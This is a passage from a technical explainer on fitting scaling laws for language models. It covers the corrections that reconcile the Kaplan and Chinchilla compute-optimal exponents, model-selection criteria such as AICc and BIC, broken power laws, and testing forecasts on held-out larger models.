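The largest change came from how the output layer is counted. This layer turns a language model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its size is the width of the network times the size of the vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens here. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both N and C. This reduces N from 5.2 million to 0.33 million for the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, but by only 8% for the largest.

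Leaving out the layer divides N and C by the same factor, which is 16 for the smallest model and close to 1 for the largest. On log-log axes, each point therefore moves down and to the left along a line with a slope of 1, and small models move furthest. If the correct line has a slope of 0.5, this makes the fitted line steeper. If the factor were the same at every model size, the points would move but the slope would not change.

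The next correction concerned the warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, the best run was about as long as the warmup or shorter. Small models had to train on extra tokens to get past it, so the best amount of data looked too large at those budgets and seemed to grow too slowly with compute. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

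Learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction after the warmup, mattered much less. The old schedule spread the decay over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs used fewer than 10 billion, so their learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03. With the other errors fixed, Porian and colleagues got 0.497 without any decay. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore mostly wrong about why their exponent differed from Kaplan's, although the exponent itself was about right.

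For each model size, the last correction tuned the batch size, the learning rate, and a setting that controls how the optimizer averages over past updates. With the old batches of 524,000 tokens, the smallest models received only a few hundred updates. The tuned batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.

This last step could have biased the estimate toward Chinchilla's exponent, because Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used. They estimated how ideal tuning at other ratios would have changed the exponent, and it moved by less than 0.032. The contribution of each correction is less certain than the final exponent, because it depends on the order in which the corrections are applied.

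### One set of runs, two exponents

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion about counting parameters, almost entirely by calculation. They asked what exponent the Chinchilla law would give if someone studied only small models and counted parameters the old way, leaving out the embeddings, which are the tables that link each token in the vocabulary to the network's internal values.

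1. The embeddings grow in proportion to the network's width. The rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width, if depth grows along with it. The total number of parameters is therefore about N + ωN^(1/3), where N excludes the embeddings. Fitting this to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained gives ω ≈ 47,500.
2. Substituting the total into the two-input law turns the size penalty into A·(N + ωN^(1/3))^(−α). The data penalty becomes B·(C/6N)^(−β), where C also excludes the embeddings.
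3. For very small models the embeddings dominate, so the size penalty falls only as N^(−α/3). The best N then grows as C^(β/(α/3+β)), which is about C^0.72 with the constants in the original Chinchilla paper. For very large models the embeddings are negligible, and the exponent returns to β/(α+β), or 0.46.
4. Between these limits the relation isn't a power law, but a power law can still fit part of it. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over the range of sizes in the old study and got an exponent of 0.74. With the corrected constants they got 0.78.

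With ω ≈ 47,500, a model with a million non-embedding parameters has another 4.7 million in its embeddings. A model with a billion non-embedding parameters has another 47 million, which raises its total by about 5%. Most of the Chinchilla runs used models with over 500 million parameters, where including embeddings in the count makes little difference, but many of the Kaplan runs used models with fewer than 100 million.

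Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. This suggests that the choice of which parameters to count can alone explain nearly the whole gap between 0.73 and 0.5. Porian and colleagues found that warmup also had a substantial effect. Their experiments were about a thousand times larger, so their breakdown of the causes is probably closer to what happened in the original study.

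### Why the fit gave no warning

All these problems are systematic errors, which push the results in a consistent direction and so don't average out over more runs as random errors tend to. The 95% interval for the reproduced exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.82 to 0.85, and more runs with the same mistakes would only have narrowed it around the wrong value.

R-squared was highest for the least accurate method in the table and slightly lower for the most accurate one, so it didn't help in choosing between them. AICc and BIC wouldn't have helped either. Every method fits N = N₀·C^a, which has two adjustable parameters, so the penalty for parameters is the same for all of them. The corrections also change the data points, and AICc and BIC can only compare curves fitted to the same points.

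A preference for clean trends contributed to the error. When Kaplan and colleagues included the embedding parameters in N, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on N. They left the embeddings out because models of different depths then fell on a single line. That was reasonable for predicting the loss of a fully trained model, but it distorted their estimate of how best to spend a fixed amount of compute.

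Some of the errors also cancelled in the curve of loss against compute. The long warmup and large batches made small models perform worse than they should have, while omitting the output layer from the compute count made them appear to use less compute. Porian and colleagues found that the loss curves from their first and last experiments nearly overlapped, so someone who looked only at the lowest loss for each compute budget could easily have missed the problem. Fitting a power law with a floor was more revealing, because it extrapolated well only when they had tuned the optimizer for each model size.

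### The Chinchilla law that missed its own data

The later study also contained a serious error. Its third method gave an exponent close to those from the other two, but the fitted law behind it was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *Chinchilla Scaling* without access to the original losses.

They recovered the data from a scatter plot in the paper showing each run's compute and model size by position and its loss by color. They converted the figure to a format that stores the coordinates and color of every point, then used the axis labels and color scale to turn these into numbers. The scale had only 256 colors, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they left out five that had unusually high losses and very little data for their model size, and fitted the two-input law to the other 240.

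| Constant | Published | Refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Rounding was one of two reasons the published law fit the recovered losses poorly. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty for a run on 100 billion tokens by about 13%, or 0.04 nats. That is several times the typical noise in a well-run experiment. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments in the paper's source file. Using them closed about 87% of the gap in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, between the published law and the refitted one.

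The rest came from the fitting program, which stopped too early. It minimized the average error per run instead of the sum over all runs. Averaging over more than 400 runs made each improvement more than 400 times smaller, and the program was set to stop when improvements became too small. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this cause after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper.

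#### Intervals that needed 600,000 runs

The paper's uncertainty estimates already gave reason for caution. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted each method to 100 random samples, each with 80% of the data, and reported the range of the middle 80% of the exponents. The last column comes from their projections of the best amount of data for a 67-billion-parameter model. For the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the interval and the projection follow from the constants and errors they report.

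| Method | Exponent for N | 80% interval | Tokens for 67 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 1.5 trillion |
| Parabolas | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 1.7 trillion |
| Two-input law, as published | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 4.1 trillion |
| Two-input law, refitted | 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.54 | 1.2 trillion |

The published interval for the two-input law is 0.001 wide, and the printed estimate of 0.46 falls outside it. The refit gave an interval about 50 times as wide. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, narrowing the refit's interval to the published width would take 2,500 times as many runs. The refit used 240 runs, so that would be about 600,000, and the study had fewer than 500. The program had also stopped early on the random samples, barely moving from its starting values, so it gave nearly the same result each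 time.

The narrow interval doesn't overlap the intervals from the other two methods. At Chinchilla's scale, the published law also recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. They noticed that the third method favored smaller models and attributed this to a slight bend in the true relation and to their fitting method, which gave little weight to low-compute runs that the law fitted badly. Their explanation was plausible, but the refit brought the recommendation back to about 20, so most of the conflict came from the fitting error.

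The refit uses only part of the data, and its estimate of B is very uncertain. Including the five unusual runs raises B from 2,085 to 12,530 (standard error 61,650), but raises the recommended ratio only to about 26 tokens per parameter.

### Parabolas and perfect data

The parabola method avoids the two-input law, but Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla approach 2*, describe systematic biases in its fits, even when the data contain no noise. These biases arise because loss at a fixed budget usually isn't a parabola in log N.

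Let x be the natural logarithm of a model's size relative to the best size for the budget. The two-input law then gives

loss = constant + K·(e^(−αx)/α + e^(βx)/β)

where K depends on the budget. If α and β are equal, the curve is symmetrical and a parabola fitted to evenly spaced sizes around the best one has its lowest point in the right place. If they differ, one side of the curve is steeper, and the parabola's lowest point shifts.

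Suppose α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, as in the published law, and a developer trains five models at each budget, each three times the size of the one before. There is no noise. The error depends on where the five sizes lie:

| Sizes, as multiples of the best size | Error in the estimated best size |
|---|---|
| 1/9 to 9 | 4% too large |
| 1/27 to 3 | 1% too small |
| 1/81 to 1 | 27% too small |

In the last case, the parabola has an R-squared of 0.999.

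If the measured sizes have the same position relative to the best size at every budget, the estimate of the best size is wrong by a constant factor and the exponent is still correct. If that position changes with the budget, the exponent is wrong too. For example, if a developer's models cover the best size evenly at the smallest budget but only just reach it at a budget a thousand times larger, the error goes from 4% too large to 27% too small, and the estimated exponent is 0.40 instead of the true 0.45. With models on both sides of the best size, as Hoffmann and colleagues made sure to have, the bias should be much smaller for exponents this similar.

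### Which conclusions survive

The main advice, to increase model size and data at about the same rate, has held up well. It doesn't depend on the faulty fit, since two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the parabola method on two other datasets and got 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code. The refitted law, the tuned runs of Porian and colleagues, and the tiny models of Pearce and Song all gave exponents close to 0.5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that the advice is robust.

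The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is consistent with any ratio between 4 and 40 for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more. The best ratio may also depend on the data and training method. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.518 on the OpenWebText2 dataset, and they cite a DeepSeek study that got 0.578 on it. DeepSeek attributed its higher value to better data, but Porian and colleagues suspect that it came from repeating the same text.

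A single exponent may not hold at every scale. Hoffmann and colleagues got different lines when they fitted the low, middle and high thirds of their compute range separately, which suggests that the best models at very large budgets may be smaller than their law predicts.

The form of the two-input law is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a rival on a full grid of model and data sizes. The two laws fit about equally well, with R-squared values of 0.995 and 0.998, but the two-input law's error is about three times the rival's when forecasting bigger models. In the paper's farthest extrapolation on that grid, the errors are nearly equal, so the rival isn't clearly better for long extrapolations.

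### What the plausibility checks would have caught

The previous section gave five checks for a fitted curve: bounds, direction, limits, the sign and size of its exponents, and agreement with other laws. The first four would have given little or no warning of the six errors here, and the fifth would have missed two of them.

| Error | Result of the five checks | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
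| Output layer left out | warning from the fifth | fitting the exponent with both ways of counting |
| Warmup too long | warning from the fifth | comparing the best run lengths with the warmup |
| Batches too large for small models | warning from the fifth | tuning a few small models separately |
| β rounded too far | pass | residuals from the printed constants |
| Fitting program stopped early | fails the fifth | comparing the three methods and their intervals |
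| Parabola bias | pass | trying the method on artificial data from a known law |

An exponent of 0.73 has the right sign and a reasonable size, since both N and D still grow with compute. The principles that guided the choice of an equation for L(N, D) give no reason to doubt it either, because they concern the equation's form and not which parameters to count. Its behavior at large compute is a little suspicious, because tokens per parameter fall as C^(−0.46) and are already below one at Gopher's budget. But in 2020 nobody had a reliable standard for what that ratio should be.

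The fifth check gave a stronger warning. Besides the crossing loss curves described earlier, Kaplan and colleagues found that data must grow as C^0.54 to keep overfitting under control, while their rule for the best split increased data only as C^0.26. They concluded that training would eventually run into overfitting even if it never repeated any text. The check correctly showed that the laws couldn't all hold, but not which one was wrong or that the cause lay in the smallest models.

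Finding the cause took new runs or a recount, which outsiders can do only if a paper reports enough detail. Li and colleagues surveyed papers, found that many omitted basic facts, and propose a checklist for authors. The most useful details here would have been each model's parameter count with and without embeddings, the warmup and batch size for each run, the final losses, and the fitting code. With the losses and code, anyone could have restarted the Chinchilla fit from the published constants and seen the error fall further. Mlodozeniec and Frei's search method also shows how far a fit could still be from the best one. Neither test would have revealed the missing output layer or the long warmup, because those mistakes were already in the data.

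## Occam's razor as a rule for choosing a curve

Penalties for extra parameters couldn't have settled the Kaplan and Chinchilla dispute, because the competing fits had the same number of parameters. More often, the rival forms have different numbers of parameters, and people appeal to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that account for the facts about equally well. For curves, this usually means keeping the form with fewer adjustable parameters unless the extra parameters improve the fit enough to justify including them. Statisticians have several formulas for how much improvement is enough, and the formulas disagree widely when only a few models have been measured.

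### The price of a parameter

The three standard formulas add a penalty to the fitting error. For a least-squares fit to n models whose losses have normally distributed errors of constant size, they are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2K

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + K·ln n

RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, and K is the number of quantities estimated from the data. K includes the noise variance, the typical squared size of the random errors, because the fit estimates it along with the curve. A power law therefore has K = 3 without a floor and K = 4 with one. The best form is the one with the lowest criterion value, and only differences between these values are meaningful.

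The statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced AIC in the early 1970s to correct for overfitting, which makes a curve match the data it was fitted to better than new data. Suppose the random errors have variance σ² and we fit a linear regression of the right form, with k coefficients, to n points. The average squared error is σ²(1 − k/n) on the fitted points but σ²(1 + k/n) on new measurements at the same scales. With five points and three coefficients, these are 0.4σ² and 1.6σ², a fourfold difference.

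Akaike showed that in large samples this optimism is about one unit of log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to the data) per estimated quantity. AIC is on a scale of twice the log-likelihood, so its penalty for K estimated quantities is 2K. Other statisticians later developed AICc, which adds a correction for small samples. The correction is exact for linear regression with normal errors. It hardly matters with hundreds of models, but it becomes very large when n, the number of models measured, is only slightly larger than K.

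### Flexible forms spread their predictions thin

BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, comes from a Bayesian argument. A Bayesian compares two forms by the probability of the measured losses under each, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible before the measurements. A law with an adjustable floor is compatible with many more sets of losses than a law without one, but its probabilities must still add up to 1, so most of those sets get less probability. If the losses fall on a straight line on log-log axes, the comparison favors the law without a floor, because its probability is concentrated on such lines.

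Suppose that before seeing any data we consider every floor between 0 and 2 nats equally likely, and that the losses then determine the floor with a standard error of 0.15. The floors that fit well cover an effective width of √(2π) × 0.15, or about 0.38, which is 19% of the original range. The probability of the data under the law with a floor, averaged over that range, is therefore only 19% of its value at the best floor. To match the law without a floor, the best floor must make the data 5.3 times as probable as having no floor does. If we had carelessly allowed any floor from 0 to 20 nats, it would have to make them 53 times as probable.

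BIC approximates this calculation without a prior. Standard errors shrink as 1/√n, so the factor needed to break even grows as √n, which on BIC's scale is 2·ln √n, or ln n. The approximation leaves out everything that doesn't grow with n, including the width of the prior. This omission is harmless with thousands of points but matters with eight. In the example, the full penalty is 2·ln 5.3, or 3.3, while BIC's is ln 8, or 2.1.

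### Forster and Sober on what simplicity is for

Scientists preferred simple curves long before they had these formulas, but philosophers struggled to justify the preference without assuming that nature is simple. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered a justification based on the goal of predicting new data in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). A more flexible family of curves always fits the old data at least as well, but part of that advantage comes from fitting noise. Akaike's result gives an estimate of that part, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of how accurately the family will predict new data. The number of parameters enters only through this correction, so simplicity is evidence about predictive accuracy even if nature is complicated.

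One consequence, as in the bias-variance trade-off, is that a form known to be false can still be the better choice.

Forster and Sober also object to explaining the razor by claiming that simple hypotheses are more probable. Every straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the claim that the true curve is a line can't be more probable than the claim that it is a parabola. A Bayesian can answer by comparing claims that don't overlap, such as "the floor is exactly zero" and "the floor is above zero". For language models, though, almost everyone rejects the first claim before fitting a curve. The remaining question is whether leaving the floor out improves the forecast.

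Their argument depends on Akaike's assumptions:

1. The old and new data come from the same law, and their scales come from the same distribution.
2. If somebody repeated the experiment many times, the parameter estimates would be roughly normally distributed.
3. The sample is large.

AICc relaxes the third assumption, but none of the formulas relaxes the first. Developers deliberately violate that assumption when they forecast the loss of models far larger than any they fitted. Forster argued in *Key Concepts in Model Selection* (2000) that the standard methods deal with errors in estimating parameters but not with the separate errors of extrapolation. A low AICc is therefore evidence that a form would accurately predict the loss of another model of similar size, but much weaker evidence that it would do so for a model a thousand times larger.

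### Eight models, then five

Suppose a developer has trained eight models and wants to know whether to add a floor to a power law. The AICc penalty is 6 + 24/4 = 12 without the floor and 8 + 40/3 = 21.3 with it. The floor therefore lowers AICc only if it reduces 8·ln(RSS/8) by more than 9.3, which requires cutting RSS by more than 69%, since e^(−9.3/8) ≈ 0.31. Under BIC the penalties differ by only ln 8 ≈ 2.08, so RSS has to fall by more than 23%, since e^(−2.08/8) ≈ 0.77.

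| Models | Cut in squared error needed under AICc | Cut needed under BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | undefined | 28% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 26% |
| 7 | 86% | 24% |
| 8 | 69% | 23% |
| 10 | 45% | 21% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 4.5% |

With five models, AICc is undefined for the law with a floor because its correction term divides by n − K − 1, which is zero. With four models the divisor is negative, and a program that doesn't check for this will report a large bonus for adding the floor. BIC is still defined for five models, but it is unreliable. In a linear regression with five points, an irrelevant third coefficient cuts the squared error by 28% or more almost half the time, which is enough for BIC to favor including it.

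Leaving the noise variance out of the parameter count makes AICc too lenient. With eight models, the cut in squared error needed to justify an extra parameter falls from 69% to 50%. With five, the formula gives a number when it should be undefined. BIC's ranking is unaffected, because the omission lowers every form's penalty by the same amount.

BIC suits a developer who thinks missing a real floor is the worse mistake, while AICc suits one who is more worried about adding a floor that doesn't exist. The true law in the constructed five-model example has a floor. With eight models over the same range of compute and a 2% random error in each loss, BIC would include that floor in about nine out of ten datasets, and AICc in only about a third. If the true law had no floor, BIC would still add one, positive or negative, about 28% of the time, and AICc about 2% of the time. With twenty models,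 the two thresholds are nearly equal.

### How recent papers chose

Researchers who fit scaling laws use these rules unevenly. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, studied how the loss rises when a language model stores its weights with fewer bits. They tried six ways of adding the number of bits, P, to the two-input law and compared them on held-out runs. The best reached an R-squared of 0.84 with four parameters for the new effect. They chose another, with three parameters and an R-squared of 0.82, in which fewer bits simply make the model behave as if it were smaller:

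N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P/γ))

Kumar and colleagues chose their form for its simplicity and interpretability, and acknowledged that several forms were reasonable fits. They also said it had the fewest parameters, but two of the six forms had only two parameters each. Those forms scored 0.71 and 0.75.

The rejected form had 11% less squared error on the held-out runs. Held-out error already reflects overfitting, so Forster and Sober's argument gives no reason to penalize the fourth parameter further. The simpler law was preferred because people can understand and reuse it, which is sensible but isn't evidence that it predicts better.

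Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, used AICc to choose a curve from only seven points. They trained neural networks to predict how metals respond to light, using training sets of 2,500 to 160,000 materials, and averaged three runs at each size. For all three network designs, a broken power law, one whose exponent changes at some scale, had the best AICc. The exponent was 0.15 to 0.18 for small datasets and 0.38 to 0.42 for large ones, with the change at roughly 27,000 to 52,000 materials. Only two or three of the seven points lie beyond the change, so the estimate of the steeper exponent depends on those few.

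Their AICc values show how they counted parameters. Adding a floor to the plain power law raised AICc by exactly 7.00 for every design. With seven points, this happens if the best floor is zero and the parameter count K leaves out the noise variance. Including the variance would make the increase 14. Under that stricter count, the broken law would need 86% less squared error than the power law to match its AICc. It had 91% to 98% less, so it would still have had a lower AICc. The AIC formula printed in the paper would reward larger errors, but the reported values are consistent with the standard formula.

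Großmann and colleagues did not always use the curve with the lowest AICc. When they varied the size of the network instead of the data, a power law with a floor had the lowest AICc for two designs, and a broken law had a slightly lower one for the third (−56.10 against −54.73). They used the power law with a floor for all three so that the designs would be comparable. This seems fair, because a difference of 1.4 is small.

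Everett and Qiu (2026) make the most careful comparison in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*. They trained models of 51, 124 and 253 million parameters with four optimizers for up to 256 times the usual number of tokens, then fitted seven forms to the resulting 76 losses. Two forms, including the two-input law, missed by more than 0.014 nats on average and left U-shaped residuals. The other five missed by about 0.003 nats.

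AICc for those five forms ranged only from −818.2 to −822.8. Everett and Qiu chose the form with the lowest AICc, which has 18 parameters and a single model-size exponent shared by all four optimizers. They shared the exponent because three sizes can't reliably determine four separate ones. The ranking kept changing when they refitted the forms to resampled data, and they say their choice isn't evidence that the form is uniquely correct.

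The sample size in AICc and BIC can mislead here, because the formulas treat the data as 76 independent losses, but the data include only three model sizes from which to estimate the size exponent. Sharing parameters is also what "more unified" refers to in Forster and Sober's title, since a theory that explains several sets of data with one constant has fewer ways to fit the noise in each.

### The case for richer forms

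Some researchers think the usual forms are too simple to begin with. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that a power law, with or without a floor, can only move in one direction and can't form an S-shape on linear axes. Real scores sometimes do both. In double descent, for example, the error gets worse as scale increases before it improves again. Their alternative is

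y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · …

where y is the score, x is the scale, and every bracket adds a break. For each break, d is the scale at which it occurs, c is the change in the exponent, and f controls how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the equation is a power law with a floor, a.

A scaling law with one break has six parameters, or K = 7 with the noise variance, so AICc is undefined for fewer than nine models. With twelve models, the law would have to cut the squared error of a power law with a floor by about 90% to get a lower AICc. A formal penalty is therefore unlikely to select such a curve when few models have been measured. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a law with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is not evidence for the law.

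The argument for the broken law rests on extrapolation. Compared with four older forms, the law extrapolated most accurately on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next-best form did so on 14% and 10%. On one task, recognizing bird species from ten examples of each, the law's typical error across six networks was 1.1% to 3.0%, against 1.5% to 5.2% for the best older form for each network, and the law was more accurate for five of the six.

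*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several inputs at once, such as model size, data and the number of training steps. The unified law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On losses from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, its typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the two-input law.

These results are strong, but in simulations without noise, the unified law could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to it. A form that allows breaks can follow one that has begun to show in the data, but it can't predict one far beyond the largest model, which limits its use for long forecasts.

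A more modest proposal is to add a single parameter. The law in *Skaling* is

L = E + (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^k

With k = 1, this is the two-input law. Any other value makes the benefit of extra data depend on model size, as it did in the losses that *Skaling* examined. Adding k improved long extrapolations unevenly. On a new grid of 134 training runs, the average error for models well beyond the fitted range fell from 5.17% to 0.70%, but only three runs were that large. On the older grid, which had seven such runs, it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. The improvement came from this particular parameter rather than from extra flexibility in general. Farseer, the law with nine constants, had larger errors than the Skaling law in every comparison on both grids, and its errors varied a lot from one refit to the next.

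The Skaling law is consistent with Occam's razor. The fit on the older grid used 302 runs, enough that another parameter lowers BIC if it cuts squared error by 2%. Someone with eight runs should still hesitate to use the law, because noise could also distort the estimate of k.

### Counting parameters is a crude measure

The equation y = a·sin(bx) has two adjustable parameters, like a straight line. But with a large enough b, the wave oscillates so fast that it can pass as close as you like to almost any set of points, however many there are. AICc and BIC would give both equations the same penalty and rank the sine wave higher for its nearly perfect fit, although its forecasts would be worthless. Conversely, a floor restricted to between 1.6 and 1.8 counts as a full parameter but adds hardly any flexibility.

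The same thing happens with real scaling laws, to a lesser degree. Everett and Qiu gave each optimizer its own size exponent, which added three parameters. In one family of forms, this reduced the typical error in predicting a model size left out of the fit from 0.036 to 0.014 nats, but in another it raised the error from 0.059 to 0.184. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* compares its law with three simplified versions that can approximate the same curves given enough breaks. The full law still extrapolated best most often, which Caballero and colleagues attribute to the assumptions built into its structure, such as how the curve approaches its limits.

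The parameter count is most reliable when one form is a special case of the other and the extra parameter has a mild effect, as with a power law with and without a floor. For forms that differ more, the Bayesian average works better because it measures flexibility by the range of losses a form would have allowed. It would penalize the sine wave heavily and the narrow floor hardly at all. However, using it requires stating and defending a prior.

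### Straight on which axes?

Every two-parameter law in this dispute is a straight line on some axes, so the common view that a straight line is the simplest curve can't decide between them. AICc and BIC don't take straightness into account. The log-linear form and the power law both have K = 3, so their penalties are equal and only the fit can separate them.

As with R-squared, the analyst has to put the fits on the same scale before comparing them. If a fit used the logarithm of the loss, the analyst has to add 2·Σ ln L, twice the sum of the logarithms of the measured losses, to its AIC, AICc or BIC. For the five constructed losses, this correction reduces the power law's apparent lead from 12.4 to 3.6.

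Units can also hide a parameter. The broken law that won in the materials study had no multiplier in front:

L = (D_c/D)^(α₂) · (1 + D_c/D)^(α₁−α₂)

At the break, where D = D_c, this equation forces the loss to be 2^(α₁−α₂), which is 0.83 for one of the networks. Recording the same losses in other units would break that relation and spoil the fit. Adding a multiplier fixes the problem, but the version with one that Großmann and colleagues tried has four parameters. With seven points and the noise variance counted as a parameter, that version has a worse AICc than the plain power law for all three networks. The drop in error is so large that the bend may well be real, but the bent curve has the better AICc only because leaving out the multiplier appears to save a parameter.

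A reasonable safeguard is to compare only forms that keep their shape when the units change. Kaplan and colleagues used much the same principle when they required their equation to allow for a constant factor. The log-linear form and the power law both pass this test, so the choice between them has to rest on bounds and limits, which don't depend on how the curves are plotted.

### A floor that is really there

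In the example with eight models, AICc selected a curve without a floor about two thirds of the time, even though a floor existed. This may be the right choice for predicting the loss of another model of similar size, because a badly estimated floor can do more harm than none. But a curve without a floor must eventually fall below the lowest possible loss, which is a problem when forecasting a million times beyond the data.

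The developer can use knowledge from outside the fitted points to settle whether a floor exists, instead of ignoring the floor or estimating it from scratch. Großmann and colleagues argue that a floor is unavoidable for natural language but should vanish for their task, given enough data and a large enough network, because a computer calculation determines every right answer. By this argument, the floor in their fits for network size reflects the fixed amount of training data.

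If larger studies of similar text suggest a value for the floor, the developer can fix it there and fit only A and α. The law then has K = 3, like the floorless law, and AICc is defined even for five models. The fixed value may still be wrong, so the developer should repeat the fit with other plausible values and report how much the forecasts change.

Another option is to keep both laws and average their forecasts. A common rule gives each form a weight proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is its AICc minus the lowest AICc. A form with Δ = 2 gets 37% of the best form's weight, and one with Δ = 10 gets less than 1%. Averaging avoids discarding a real floor over a small difference in AICc, but the weights still rely on Akaike's assumption about scale, so they shouldn't override good evidence of a floor in a distant forecast.

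### Trying many curves

The formulas penalize a form for its parameters but not for the number of forms tried. Suppose a researcher with eight models tries ten forms, each of which adds one useless parameter to the power law. If the forms succeed or fail independently, at least one will score better than the power law on BIC 96% of the time, and on AICc 19% of the time. Real candidates resemble one another, so the true figures would be lower. Readers can't detect the problem if a report mentions only the winning form.

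Forster and Sober discuss an extreme version, in which someone could fit a complicated curve and then declare that the family under consideration had only ever contained that curve. The family would then have no adjustable parameters and receive no penalty. Akaike's estimate is fair for a family chosen without looking at the data, but choosing the family afterwards is a way of fitting the data that the penalty doesn't count. The same problem may affect a scaling law that someone presents as a principle after rounding its constants to neat values.

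Researchers have many candidate laws to choose from. In the benchmark that Li and colleagues used to test their method for choosing runs, six of the eight tasks have ten candidate laws each. The laws for the simplest task have about 4 parameters on average, and those for the most complex have 29. Li and colleagues warn that the final fit can depend heavily on which family of laws the researcher picks.

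AI agents can now search for scaling laws, and they can try far more functional forms than a person would. The first version of the SLDBench benchmark gave agents all the experimental results in eight scenarios and tested whether they could find a law. *SLDBench v2* (2026) expands the collection to 127 scenarios and tests agents on 30 difficult ones. The agents also have to choose which experiments to run, pay the recorded cost of each, and revise their law as results come in.

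When a search tries many laws, the best defense against choosing one that fits by chance is to test them on data the searcher can't see. *SLDBench v2* scores each law on hidden extrapolation targets, so an agent gains nothing from a form that happens to fit only the visible points. This protection weakens if an agent or a researcher repeatedly sees the score, adjusts the law and resubmits it, because the targets gradually become part of the data used for fitting.

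The benchmark is biased against simple laws because its 30 scenarios were chosen for having a reference power-law fit with an R-squared below 0.8. It is more informative about how agents gather evidence. They preferred cheap experiments and spent, on average, between 8% and 44% of what the full set would have cost. This sometimes produced good predictions, but it also left out conditions the agents needed to observe to extrapolate, and a penalty on parameters can't make up for those missing experiments.

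## Testing a curve on models it was not fitted to

AICc and BIC estimate how well a curve would predict new models of about the same size as the fitted ones, but developers usually want to predict much larger models. They can measure that kind of error directly by holding out some of their trained models, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the held-out losses.

### Hold out the largest models

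In most of machine learning, people choose held-out examples at random because the finished system will face new examples of the same kind. A random choice is a poor test of a scaling law because it often tests only interpolation. In the constructed five-model example, if the developer holds out the model at C = 100, almost any smooth curve will come close to its loss.

Leave-one-out testing holds out each model in turn. With five models, the developer fits the curve five times, each time to four models, and predicts the loss of the one left out. The table shows the results for the same example, without noise. Each entry is the true loss minus the predicted loss.

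| Model left out | Log-linear | Power law, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| C = 10 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| C = 100 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| C = 1,000 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| C = 10,000 | +0.19 | +0.11 |

At C = 10^6, the log-linear form misses by 0.39 and the power law by 0.23, compared with average misses of 0.12 and 0.09, or about 4% to 5% of the loss. The averages are misleadingly low because three of the five tests are interpolations and one predicts a smaller model. Only the last row resembles the real forecast, so it should be reported separately.

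Even that row is weak evidence when the losses are noisy. With random errors of 0.03 in each loss, a power law with a floor, which is the true form here, would typically mispredict the largest model's loss by about 0.07. The power law without a floor would predict that loss more accurately roughly one time in seven.

Some researchers also use leave-one-out fits to put error bars on a law's parameters. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026), which studies models that generate simulated particle collisions, reports errors from refits that each leave out one of 18 runs. The refits agree closely partly because any two of them share 16 runs. Their standard deviation is therefore too small to use as a standard error, so statisticians multiply it by (n − 1)/√n, which is about 4 for 18 runs.

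### What it costs to give up a model

The largest model is the most useful one to hold out, but also the most useful one to include in the fit. In the five-model example with errors of 0.03, the forecast for C = 10^6 has a standard error of 0.06 when the law with a floor is fitted to all five losses. The standard error rises to 0.07 without the middle model and to 0.12 without the largest.

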